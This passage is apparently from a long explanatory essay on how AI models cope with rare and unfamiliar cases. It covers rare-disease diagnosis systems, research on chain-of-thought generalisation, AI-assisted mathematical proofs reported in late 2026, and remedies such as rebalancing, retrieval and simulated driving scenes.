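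The researchers then replaced LIRICAL's catalogue with each model's lists and had the tool rank diseases for about 8,000 patients. With Claude's lists, LIRICAL found about as many correct diagnoses as with Orphanet, a European catalogue maintained by experts, though fewer than with its usual catalogue. When asked to diagnose the same patients directly, the models rarely put the right answer in their top ten for more than 10% of patients. The models had useful knowledge about the diseases but did not use it to diagnose the patients, much as Gemini 3 Pro had stored facts that it failed to recall.

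The gap may be smaller than it looks. In another study in the meta-analysis, GPT-4o ranked the correct disease first for 19.9% of patients from the same collection, so the 10% figure is probably due partly to the prompt or to strict scoring. A tool that scores every disease still has an advantage over a model that must generate the right name unaided, and the advantage should be greatest for names that rarely appear.

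In the same study, the quality of the models' lists had no meaningful correlation with how common the disease was, so rarity may not be the main problem. The lists for some ultra-rare diseases were as good as those for much better-known ones. This may be because the number of patients with a disease is a poor measure of how much text describes it, since a disease with 50 known patients can have a detailed literature.

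### Systems built for scarce data

A catalogue can also supply training data for diseases with hardly any recorded patients. *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* describes a system that learns in three steps:

1. It treats each disease's catalogue entry as one "standard case", a row of ones and zeros that marks which findings are present.
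2. It creates more cases from these. One method blends two randomly chosen cases. If one disease causes seizures and short stature and another causes deafness and short stature, an equal blend has a value of 1 for short stature and 0.5 for each of the others. Another method replaces some findings with vaguer or unrelated ones, to imitate the gaps and noise in real records.
3. It trains classifiers on the enlarged set. The two that worked well were a small neural network and a version of naive Bayes, a method that adds up the evidence from each finding separately.

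The blending step is interpolation in the mathematical sense, but that does not determine how the finished system diagnoses a patient. Naive Bayes applies a learned weight to each finding, which is a simple kind of pattern. The neural network could have learned either to interpolate from similar cases or to apply general patterns.

DeepRare, which its developers published in *Nature* in February 2026, looks up knowledge kept outside the model. It is an agent, meaning a language model that chooses its own next steps and uses other software. *AI agents in clinical practice* lists its main components, which extract the findings from a patient's record, rank any genetic variants, and consult guidelines and genomic databases. DeepRare then produces a ranked list of diagnoses. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* notes that DeepRare links each diagnosis to supporting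 evidence so that a physician can check the reasoning.

The version in the meta-analysis runs on DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024. Its top-ranked diagnosis was correct in about 57.2% of 5,426 cases from seven public collections, compared with 25.6% for the baseline. Nguyen and colleagues report 69.1% when the system had sequencing data from the protein-coding parts of the genome. The 57.2% is an average over the public collections, so the two figures may come from different patients.

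DeepRare's accuracy ranged from 73% on a collection with many patients per disease to 29% on one drawn from hospital records that covered 355 diseases. The lower figure is probably closer to what a hospital could expect. A system that searches the literature can benefit from leaked cases in a second way, by finding the published report of the patient it is diagnosing.

The model's results don't show whether it relies on general patterns or on similar cases, because a guideline and a report of a similar patient could both lead it to the same answer. A tester could find out by removing one kind of source and running the same cases again.

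RareSeek shows more clearly how much looking things up helps. On the Phenopacket Store, most models without lookup scored between 19% and 24%, while RareSeek scored 41.4% with access to the links between findings and diseases in two expert catalogues. This is somewhat higher than Exomiser's 35.5% on a similar selection of cases. These results suggest that a language model and a curated catalogue work better together than either does alone.

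### An OpenAI model and 18 unsolved cases

In June 2026, researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and OpenAI reported in *NEJM AI* that they had tested o3 Deep Research on the cases of patients whom specialists had failed to diagnose. o3 Deep Research is a 2025 model that can search the literature and reason at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes the study in detail.

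For each of 376 unsolved cases, the team gave the model the patient's findings and a filtered table of genetic variants, usually with data from both parents. They asked the model for the most plausible genetic explanation and the supporting evidence. At least two team members reviewed each candidate. A finding counted as a diagnosis only after experts had classified the variant as a likely cause, a certified laboratory had confirmed it and the clinical team had told the family.

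| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% |

Doctors elsewhere had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but the results had not reached the team's records. The other 11, or 2.9% of the cases, were new. One of the patients began to lose muscle strength at nine and was diagnosed just before she turned 28. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) cites a charity's count of 60 published cases of her disease.

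The researchers did not measure how much work false leads caused, so the number of false leads is unknown. If the model proposed one explanation per case, experts had to review about 21 for every diagnosis. Cases with known answers give some idea of the model's error rate. It found the right answer in two separate runs for 48 of 51 patients with various rare conditions, but for only 45 of 57 with neuromuscular disease. Its average confidence score on the known cases was 85.6 when it was consistently right and 42.1 when it was wrong or unsure, so the scores may have helped experts choose where to start.

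The study also had no comparison group. Medical knowledge had grown since the earlier analyses, so experts who reviewed the cases again without the model might have solved some of the same ones. OpenAI notes that other reanalyses of heavily reviewed cases also report single-digit gains. The model's main contribution may have been speed, since it took about six to ten minutes per case, according to ABC News.

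Some of the diagnoses depended mostly on finding existing knowledge. In several cases, public databases already listed the variant as a cause of disease, but no one had connected it with the patient. Making that connection requires neither a similar earlier patient nor a new pattern.

Other cases are better evidence that the model uses general patterns. In one patient with early psychosis, the model flagged a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22. It combined this with the patient's heart, immune, developmental and psychiatric problems and suggested that a piece of the chromosome was missing. The input did not list this deletion, but further sequencing confirmed it. The model apparently used both the general fact that a missing stretch of DNA can spoil sequencing readings there and the known features of the resulting syndrome.

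In two other cases, the model explained the patient's condition with two genes, although the prompt had asked for only one. A system that copied the diagnosis of the most similar patient would be unlikely to give such an answer unless an earlier case involved the same pair. Pattern-based generalisation should have the advantage here, because these are new combinations of familiar parts. However, the researchers picked out these few successes afterwards, and nobody controlled which cases were in the model's training data. The examples show that the model can sometimes reason beyond a close precedent, but not how often it does.

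### How wrong suggestions affect physicians

In all these uses, a physician has to decide whether to believe the system. Yu and colleagues studied this decision with 28 physicians, who each diagnosed five patients from the hospital's records. They first gave their own diagnosis, then saw ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and finally read its reasoning. They could revise their answer after each step.

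The suggestions made the less experienced physicians significantly more accurate but gave specialists no significant benefit. When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, physicians often failed to improve, and some abandoned a better answer. A wrong list may therefore mislead a physician as the first banker's electrocardiogram misled the residents. The exercise used old records and few cases, so the size of the effect in a clinic is uncertain. But the less experienced physicians, who gain most from a good list, are probably also the least able to recognise a bad one, and bad lists are most likely for diseases the system has never learned.

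## How language models handle problems unlike their training data

Outside medicine, researchers can avoid leaked test cases by inventing tasks that use new combinations of commands, altered rules for familiar tasks, or languages nobody speaks. Early models failed many of these tests. Later models do much better, largely because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers now disagree about what this written reasoning shows.

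### Three early failures

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands into actions. "Turn left twice and jump" becomes two left turns and a jump. Some versions of the test show "jump" in very few combinations during training, while others leave out a whole phrase such as "jump around right" (*Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, 2020). The language has only about 20 words and 20 grammar rules, but *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) reports that the networks of the time could not systematically handle new combinations of familiar words.

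Larger models handled new combinations of commands in the SCAN test with some help. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-3 got 16.7% of these combinations right with an ordinary prompt and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting. In this method, described in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), eight examples show the model how to split a long command into short ones, and 14 more show how to translate commands into actions. The model could therefore apply the pattern, but people had shown it how to break the problem up, which is much of what SCAN tests.

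Wu and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did worse on familiar tasks when they changed the rules. One task was addition in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89, because a column carries when it reaches nine. There is no exact rerun with recent models, but *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tested later models on word problems with a changed premise. Suppose Anna buys four boxes of ten pencils and gives seven away. If each box had held 12, she would have 41 left. GPT-4o got 93.1% of such problems right. Its score fell to 68.6% when it first had to work out a missing quantity, such as how many pencils Anna gave away if she has 33 left. These problems use ordinary arithmetic, so they are easier than base 9 in one respect.

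Language models still make errors in long answers when a question changes a premise. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested how well six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, could trace the consequences of imagined changes to the world. All six were far from perfect, although they did better on scientific and technical questions, where stable mechanisms often determine the consequences. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

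Shift ciphers replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "omf". The decoding procedure is the same for every shift, but shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are by far the most common in internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with these three shifts but fewer than 3% with any other shift.

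OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason before answering, largely closed this gap. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that it did about as well on rare versions of five tasks as on common ones. For example, it formed acronyms correctly 99.9% of the time from the second letter of each word and 100% of the time from the first. A difference reappeared when the team made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was much better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

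Accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% when the hidden message was an improbable string of words to 92% when it was a probable one. This could reflect common cases outweighing a rare one, but a model that applies the right rule with occasional slips would show the same trend. If it misreads 1% of letters, it will get every letter of a 40-letter message right only 67% of the time. It can correct a slip in an ordinary sentence by guessing the intended word, but not in an improbable one. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found signs of both memorisation and genuine but error-prone reasoning in models that wrote out their steps.

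### Is written reasoning a mirage?

Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) made the strongest criticism of them in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*. They trained networks from scratch to know exactly what the training data contained. The networks learned two operations on strings of letters. "Rotate" moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, with the intermediate string written out.

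The networks got every problem right when the pair of operations had occurred in training. The table shows what happened with new pairs.

| Pairs in training | New pair in the test | Written steps correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

For shift–shift, the networks followed the most similar pair they had learned. Given APPLE, they would correctly write PPLEA, then rotate the letters to get CCYRN instead of shifting again to get PLEAP. In the other test, the networks wrote the steps in the order they had learned but still got the right answer, because the two operations give the same result in either order.

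Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data and becomes fragile even under moderate changes. Networks trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and adding a meaningless token to the question reduced accuracy.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because its training data varied so little that the rule was again underdetermined. In the three training pairs, whenever one operation is a shift, the other is a rotation. A network that learned this as a rule would fit the data perfectly and fail on shift–shift. The team also reports 0% on tests where the training data contained only rotations, but no learner could pass those, because nothing in the data showed what a shift does. Adding missing pairs amounting to about 0.015% of the data was enough for the networks to learn them.

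The paper's theorem does not settle the matter either. It has this form:

test error ≤ training error + 2 × B × distance + a term that shrinks with more data

B is the largest possible error score, and the distance runs from 0, when the test and training distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no cases in common. A new combination has a distance of 1, so the theorem only guarantees that the error is at most slightly more than 2B. The error can't exceed B anyway, so the theorem allows any result from complete success to complete failure.

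Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that a network with about 600,000 weights is too small to show anything about reasoning models. He also argues that following a fixed sequence of operations is computation, whereas reasoning requires choosing between approaches and abandoning wrong ones. He points out that people also reason badly outside their field, and that the paper he criticises doesn't compare its networks with people. His objection about the task still holds, but the one about size is now weaker, because a later version of the paper found similar trends after fine-tuning models with 8 and 14 billion weights.

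In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. The models also wrote less as they approached that size, despite having room for more. Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that listing every move of the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle, could exceed the length limit on answers. When he asked instead for a program that generates the moves, several models did well in preliminary tests.

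Even without such limits, a model that has learned the pattern can still fail on larger puzzles because occasional errors add up. The Tower of Hanoi takes 255 moves with eight disks, 1,023 with ten and 4,095 with twelve. A model that knows the procedure but gets one move in a thousand wrong would solve these 77%, 36% and 2% of the time. Test design does not explain every failure, however. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated some of the experiments with better procedures, such as solving the puzzle in stages, and found that models improved in some conditions but still failed in others.

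### Turning a new problem into familiar steps

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, propose that written reasoning may help a model solve problems unlike its training data because a new problem can consist entirely of familiar steps. For example, a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German by writing the French first, even if it has never seen an English text with its German translation. Without the written French, it would have to learn to translate English directly into German, from examples it doesn't have.

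Their main theorem limits how much error builds up along the way. In its simplest form, the argument is:

chance of a wrong final answer ≤ sum of the chances of an error at each step

If each of nine steps goes wrong 1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 9% of the time. The full theorem uses a different measure of error and multiplies the sum of the steps' errors by a factor that depends on the length of each step but not on the number of steps. It also shows that using one model for every step can help, because learning from examples of one step can improve the model on the others.

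Liang and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on five operations, including reversing a sequence of symbols and removing duplicates. The table gives the model's accuracy on new problems.

| Fine-tuning data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, written out | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
| Three-step problems, written out | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
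| Three-step problems, answers only | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |

The model solved 79% of nine-step problems when it wrote out the steps, and 5% when it did not. It could also use an operation in long problems when its training data contained that operation only on its own. In these tests, accuracy on nine-step problems ranged from 67% to 87%, depending on the operation.

The steps must also record everything the next step needs, because a model that can perform every step can still lose track of where it is in the problem. At every step in the original format, the model wrote down the current sequence and the remaining operations. When the team removed this record, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%.

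The theorem assumes that each step of a new problem resembles the steps in training, and the table suggests that this is only roughly true. An accuracy of 99.3% on three-step problems implies an error rate of about 0.2% per step, but 79.3% on nine-step problems implies about 2.5%. Each step was more than ten times as error-prone in the longer problems, perhaps because they produce sequences unlike those in training. The theory also covers only models trained on written examples, not those that learn from rewards or search through many solutions.

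*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) reports that small transformers trained with written steps did better outside their training distribution than those trained on answers alone, and reached 92% on one sorting task. But written steps help only if the network can carry out each one. Neither kind of model generalised on a task that required it to track several sets of candidates and find what the sets had in common.

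### Languages designed to defeat surface similarity

Liang and colleagues had to train their model on the steps, whereas Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested whether models could follow new rules from a description alone. Their title refers to "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021 that many people use for the view that language models only reproduce statistical patterns in text. The team described invented languages to the models without giving examples of correct output, and designed the languages so that correct answers would look very unlike ordinary text.

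One experiment used pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as "qw". A model might produce these pairs just because the prompt contains them, so the team compared three prompts and collected 50 answers from each model to each prompt. They then removed explanations and other surrounding text. The table shows the median share of letter pairs in the remaining answers that came from the rare list.

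| Model | Ordinary story | Rare pairs shown, but English story requested | Story requested in a language built from the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| Qwen3 with written reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |

Seeing the rare pairs had a small effect, but the instruction to use them had a very large one. For Llama 3, a model without instruction training, the team could not reliably distinguish the two effects.

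The translation tasks were harder. In one of them, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future tense in the second, while "-jx" changes from present to past and "-kz" from future to present. A model that copies the endings gets every tense wrong. All the models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did, and Qwen3 with written reasoning sometimes matched it exactly. In the most unfamiliar task, the correct answer was mostly numerals and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with written reasoning had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0.

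Direct recall probably does not explain the successes. The team searched eight large collections of training text for 19 distinctive strings from the tasks and found only one, in unrelated contexts. The results are good evidence against the claim that models rely only on which words often occur together. They are weaker evidence against interpolation in general, because replacing symbols according to a list is a familiar task even if the symbols are new. The steep drop on the last task also shows that unfamiliar symbols made familiar operations harder. Random strings are a weak baseline, and the models are old, so newer ones may do better on all of these tasks.

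### When a learned strategy disappears

A model may stop using a good strategy it has learned when a problem is unfamiliar. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, found this after reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct final answers. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a function's code and an output, and asked for inputs that produce it.

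Suppose the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 231042. There are two ways to find an input:

1. Derivation works backwards through the function. The first digit must be 2 or 7, the second 3 or 8, and so on, which gives all 64 solutions at once.
2. Enumeration tries whole six-digit strings. Only one in 15,625 is correct.

The model was trained on 18 functions. On six new functions with outputs of the usual length, it got about 90% of problems right and used derivation 85% of the time, so it had learned a strategy that worked beyond its training functions. On new functions with longer outputs, it used derivation less than half the time. Its accuracy was only 6% on functions whose input and output differ in length. In most failures, it kept listing possible digits until it reached its length limit.

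Pang and Wang restored much of the model's use of derivation by mixing in functions that have exactly one input for each output. These problems are less like the hard tests, which ask for several solutions, but they reward derivation more clearly. Derivation became almost twice as common, and accuracy on the hard tests rose considerably. With a still larger share of these problems, the model used derivation even more often, but its accuracy fell because it had too little practice at producing several solutions and made more slips. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong pattern or made mistakes in carrying out the right one.

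The model also seemed to choose its strategy too early. A simple classifier could use the model's internal activations to predict its strategy before the model had written anything about the function. After the mixed training, such predictions were reliable only once the model had analysed the function. This fits the idea that the model had previously reacted to a problem's general appearance, although successful prediction doesn't show that the activations caused the choice.

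Other studies suggest that models must practise combining skills. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models either on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or on sequences of them. Training on single operations hardly helped with mixed sequences, while training on sequences improved both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to extend two-part solutions to problems with three to five parts, but only if it had already seen two-part examples. However, an earlier study cited in the paper found that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills they already have, so such examples may not always be necessary.

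Practice can greatly improve a model's performance on unfamiliar problems. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems that join two questions raised accuracy on problems that join three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora studied a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, as in (5 + 7) × 3 = 36. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with new structures, though some structures remained difficult. More varied practice can also help. In *Internalized Experience* (2026), Long, Dai and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed but drew it from 1,600 starting situations instead of 50, and a small model's accuracy at recognising which actions its rules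 allowed rose from 39% to 62%.

Language models handle new combinations of what they have learned better than problems that require a new strategy. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on mathematical problems and tested them on ones that required a qualitatively different approach. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. These were 2025 models with limited training on narrow sets of problems, so the result does not set a limit for the much stronger models of late 2026.

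### The proofs of late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved kind of transformation) on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), the paper constructs an operator with no such subspace.

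Both problems had been open for decades, so no training document contained the answers. This rules out the simplest explanation for a good score, that the model had seen the solution. A good score therefore shows that language models can do more than return what their training data contain.

It is much harder to say how the models got there. Three other things contributed to the results, and each makes it harder to tell what the model did by itself:

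1. People gave guidance. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who steered the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For the invariant subspace problem, an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, so people seem to have contributed less.
2. A system can search. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a one in 10,000 chance of success. After 30,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95%. A published proof therefore shows that a system can reach the result, but not how often it would do so.
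3. Computers checked the proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The invariant subspace paper also has a formal version that passed such checks.

Checking is the most important factor in applying these successes to rare cases in other fields. If a checker rejects every wrong proof, a system that is usually wrong can still produce a reliable result, and its failed attempts only waste time. A physician with an unusual patient has no such checker. The proofs are strong evidence of what models can achieve, but they give little support for trusting a single unchecked answer to an unfamiliar question.

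A checker also accepts a proof regardless of where its ideas came from. Line by line, every proof combines known rules of inference, even one that mathematicians regard as deeply original. To judge whether a proof's central ideas are new, specialists have to compare the argument with earlier work, which should be much easier with five pages than with 17 million lines.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

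These results are compatible with the proofs, because a famous conjecture has a precise statement and a definite test of success. A research report has neither, so the model has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Epoch AI also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which would make it hard for them to improve on a first attempt without an outside check. But the tasks came from a single organisation, and reusing old ideas doesn't show that a model is unable to find new ones.

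### Recombining known steps or finding new patterns

One reading of this evidence is that models solve new problems by recombining steps they already know. It explains why written reasoning helps so much, why models need practice at combining skills, and why accuracy in *OMEGA* was near zero when a problem required a new strategy. It is also consistent with the proofs. If mathematics has 1,000 standard techniques, there are 10^30 ways to arrange ten of them in a row, and people have tried hardly any. A system that knows all the techniques and can test large numbers of arrangements could prove famous theorems without inventing a new technique. Human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from known parts, so this reading doesn't necessarily diminish the achievement.

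The other reading is that models have abstracted new patterns. The best argument for it is that no system could find a proof by blind search, since trying all 10^30 arrangements at a billion per second would take about 30 trillion years. A system that finds one must have learned which techniques suit which kinds of problem, including problems that nobody had solved, and that knowledge is itself a general pattern. On a smaller scale, Pang and Wang's model worked backwards through functions it had never seen, and Zimmerman and colleagues' best models preserved tense and family relationships in symbols that don't have those meanings in ordinary text.

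A defender of the first reading can reply that similarity might guide the search. A mathematician who tries a technique because it worked on a similar-looking problem is interpolating, even if the resulting proof is new. A model might do the same, and the finished proof would not reveal it. A model might also combine the two strategies, following a general plan but carrying out each step by its resemblance to familiar steps. Similarly, the addition models that wrote out their working followed the column procedure but failed on an unfamiliar carry.

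The behavioural evidence is strongest for recombination guided by learned patterns. Models clearly do more than interpolate between whole problems, since blending old answers would not have produced these proofs or the exact translations. We don't yet know whether models also invent the steps themselves. A developer could test this by training a model only on mathematics that predates a certain technique, then giving it problems that require the technique. Success in many independent runs, without hints from people who know the answer, would be much better evidence of a new pattern than a proof of another famous theorem.

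## Choosing a remedy for rare cases

Collecting more data fixes only some failures on rare cases, though developers often respond this way. A rare disease that common ones outweigh, a fact the model can't recall and a situation nobody has recorded need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### More rare cases, or more weight on them

Extra examples help most when a rare case has close precedents but common cases outweigh them. In the earlier example of one patient with a rare disease and twenty with a common one, the exemplar formula gave the rare disease a probability of 12% at c = 1. Adding seven more patients with the rare disease at distance 1 would raise it to 52%.

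The first few examples of a rare case may have no visible effect on a neural network. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into ordinary web text and trained small networks on the result. The networks rarely learned facts that occurred eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as the number of occurrences increased from about 10 to 100. A developer who goes from two examples to six might see no improvement and wrongly conclude that more data won't help.

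If no new cases are available, developers can rebalance the ones they have. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do this. Upsampling shows the network rare cases more often, upweighting multiplies the penalty for errors on them, and subsetting discards common cases until there are equal numbers of each.

Rebalancing can weaken a shortcut. In the Waterbirds collection, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can rely on the background. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a method that automatically flags likely exceptions and gives them more weight in training. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, while accuracy on the common groups fell by one or two percentage points. This result comes from a single training run on one collection.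 Hill and colleagues found that retraining only a network's last layer also helps the worst-performing groups, mainly when the retraining data are better balanced than the original data. Retraining leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so it works only if the network has already learned to recognise the birds but relies too much on the background.

Rebalancing is much less useful when an outcome is simply infrequent. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested it on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They copied rare cases, discarded common ones, or used SMOTE, which creates new rare cases by blending existing ones. None of these methods made the models better at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, and the predicted risks generally became less accurate.

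The reason is that the model learns the wrong base rate. If a developer trains on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the correction is:

true odds = predicted odds × (number of sick people ÷ number of healthy people in the population)

Suppose 1% of the population has the disease, and a model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients gives a patient a 90% chance of having it. The predicted odds are 9, so the true odds are 9 × 1/99, or about 0.09, and the true probability is about 8%. A developer who only wants to catch more sick patients can often keep the original data and lower the probability at which the system raises an alarm.

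Discarding common cases can be especially harmful. When Liu (2026) did this in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, on a dataset with 70 common cases for every rare one, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies rose from 0.008 to 0.395. A random forest trained on an equally small balanced sample of about 50 cases did just as badly, so most of the damage probably came from having so little data left. SMOTE did much less damage. Averaged over five datasets, it raised the gap from 0.052 to 0.061, and recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities using held-out cases, then cut it to 0.021 or 0.025, depending on the method. But *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites simulations in which recalibration did not always work, and notes that none of the 71 empirical studies it reviewed had measured this kind of error.

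When there are very few rare cases, copying or blending them can lead a model to fit their peculiarities. This happened in a test with only 19 rare cases in *Improving Predictions on Highly Unbalanced Data Using Open Source Synthetic Data Upsampling* (2025). Extra cases can also strengthen a shortcut, as the photographs of blond women did in the face experiment.

Reweighting can even harm the group it is meant to help. One common method makes group membership unrelated to the outcome in the training data. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) shows that, in a logistic regression that includes group membership, this is equivalent to moving each group's predictions by:

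shift = log-odds of the outcome overall − log-odds of the outcome in the group

Suppose a disease affects 20% of a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and 10% of everyone else. The overall rate is 11%, close to the larger group's. If a system used this rate for both groups, it would give a person with a true risk of 50% a prediction of 33% in the small group and 53% in the large one. If the difference in rates is real, the system will miss more sick people in the small group.

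### Looking the answer up

Retrieval suits knowledge that exists in documents but that the model learned poorly, because it puts the precedent into the context and the model doesn't need to have stored it. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tested whether small language models preferred sentences that used a rare word correctly. For words that had occurred fewer than eight times in training, adding one training sentence that contained the word raised one model's score by 0.10 or 0.13, depending on the amount of training text. It typically lowered scores on more frequent words and on grammar.

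*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in larger systems, where retrieval often makes answers worse on questions the model could have answered from memory. Some systems therefore use retrieval only when a question seems to be about something rare.

The search can also fail on rare cases. Many retrieval systems compare embeddings and were trained on few obscure names. *RPDR* (2026) found that when such a name contains a common word such as "John", these systems mainly match the common word and can miss the right person.

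Retrieval also can't find precedents that aren't in the documents. *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context* (2026) tested systems that suggest the standard code for a hidden term in a clinical note. A simple word-matching system had the right code among its first ten suggestions 43.9% of the time for codes that occurred in more than ten training notes, but 7.7% of the time for codes that occurred in one or two. A version with retrieval got 7.0% on these rare codes. By contrast, the expert catalogues that helped with rare diseases describe each disease.

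### Simulating what nobody can collect

Some rare events are too dangerous to collect but follow laws that engineers can model. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, cite an estimate that dangerous interactions make up less than 0.03% of driving time. They studied two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, which turn camera images into a path for the car. In about 96% of each planner's simulated collisions, the planner had detected the other vehicle but chosen a bad path. The team therefore created scenes to train the planning part alone:

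1. They copied the part of the planner that chooses the path and gave it a simple map of the scene in place of video. A program could then quickly search for movements of another vehicle that would cause a crash.
2. They calculated a safe escape for each scene and discarded the 15% of scenes that had none.
3. They turned 50 scenes per planner into realistic video and trained the planner on the escapes, mixed with ordinary driving.

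The table gives collision rates on a separate set of simulated emergencies.

| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Built to defeat this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |
| Built to defeat the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Built for no particular planner, with no evasive action | 19.1% | 38.8% |

Fifty well-chosen scenes roughly halved the collision rate and hardly affected normal driving. The scenes in the last row gave DiffusionDrive no benefit. Their "correct" path was the one a driver had originally recorded, which did not react to the added vehicle, so realistic danger is not enough if the path the model learns from is poor. The test was a simulation, and the scenes included only one threatening vehicle and no pedestrians. *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports a similar improvement for SparseDrive, from 52.7% to 28.2%, although one component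 of the method made safety worse when used alone.

A simulator can have the same gap as the system it is supposed to improve. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested world models, networks that generate video of what will happen if a car follows a given path. The test used scenes from 100 real accidents, half a second before impact. Two existing models, trained almost entirely on videos that ended safely, generated a crash in only 9% and 12% of the scenes. In the others, the second vehicle disappeared, for example, or the car stopped even though its given path led to the collision. A new model that had also trained on accident videos generated a crash in 86% of the scenes.

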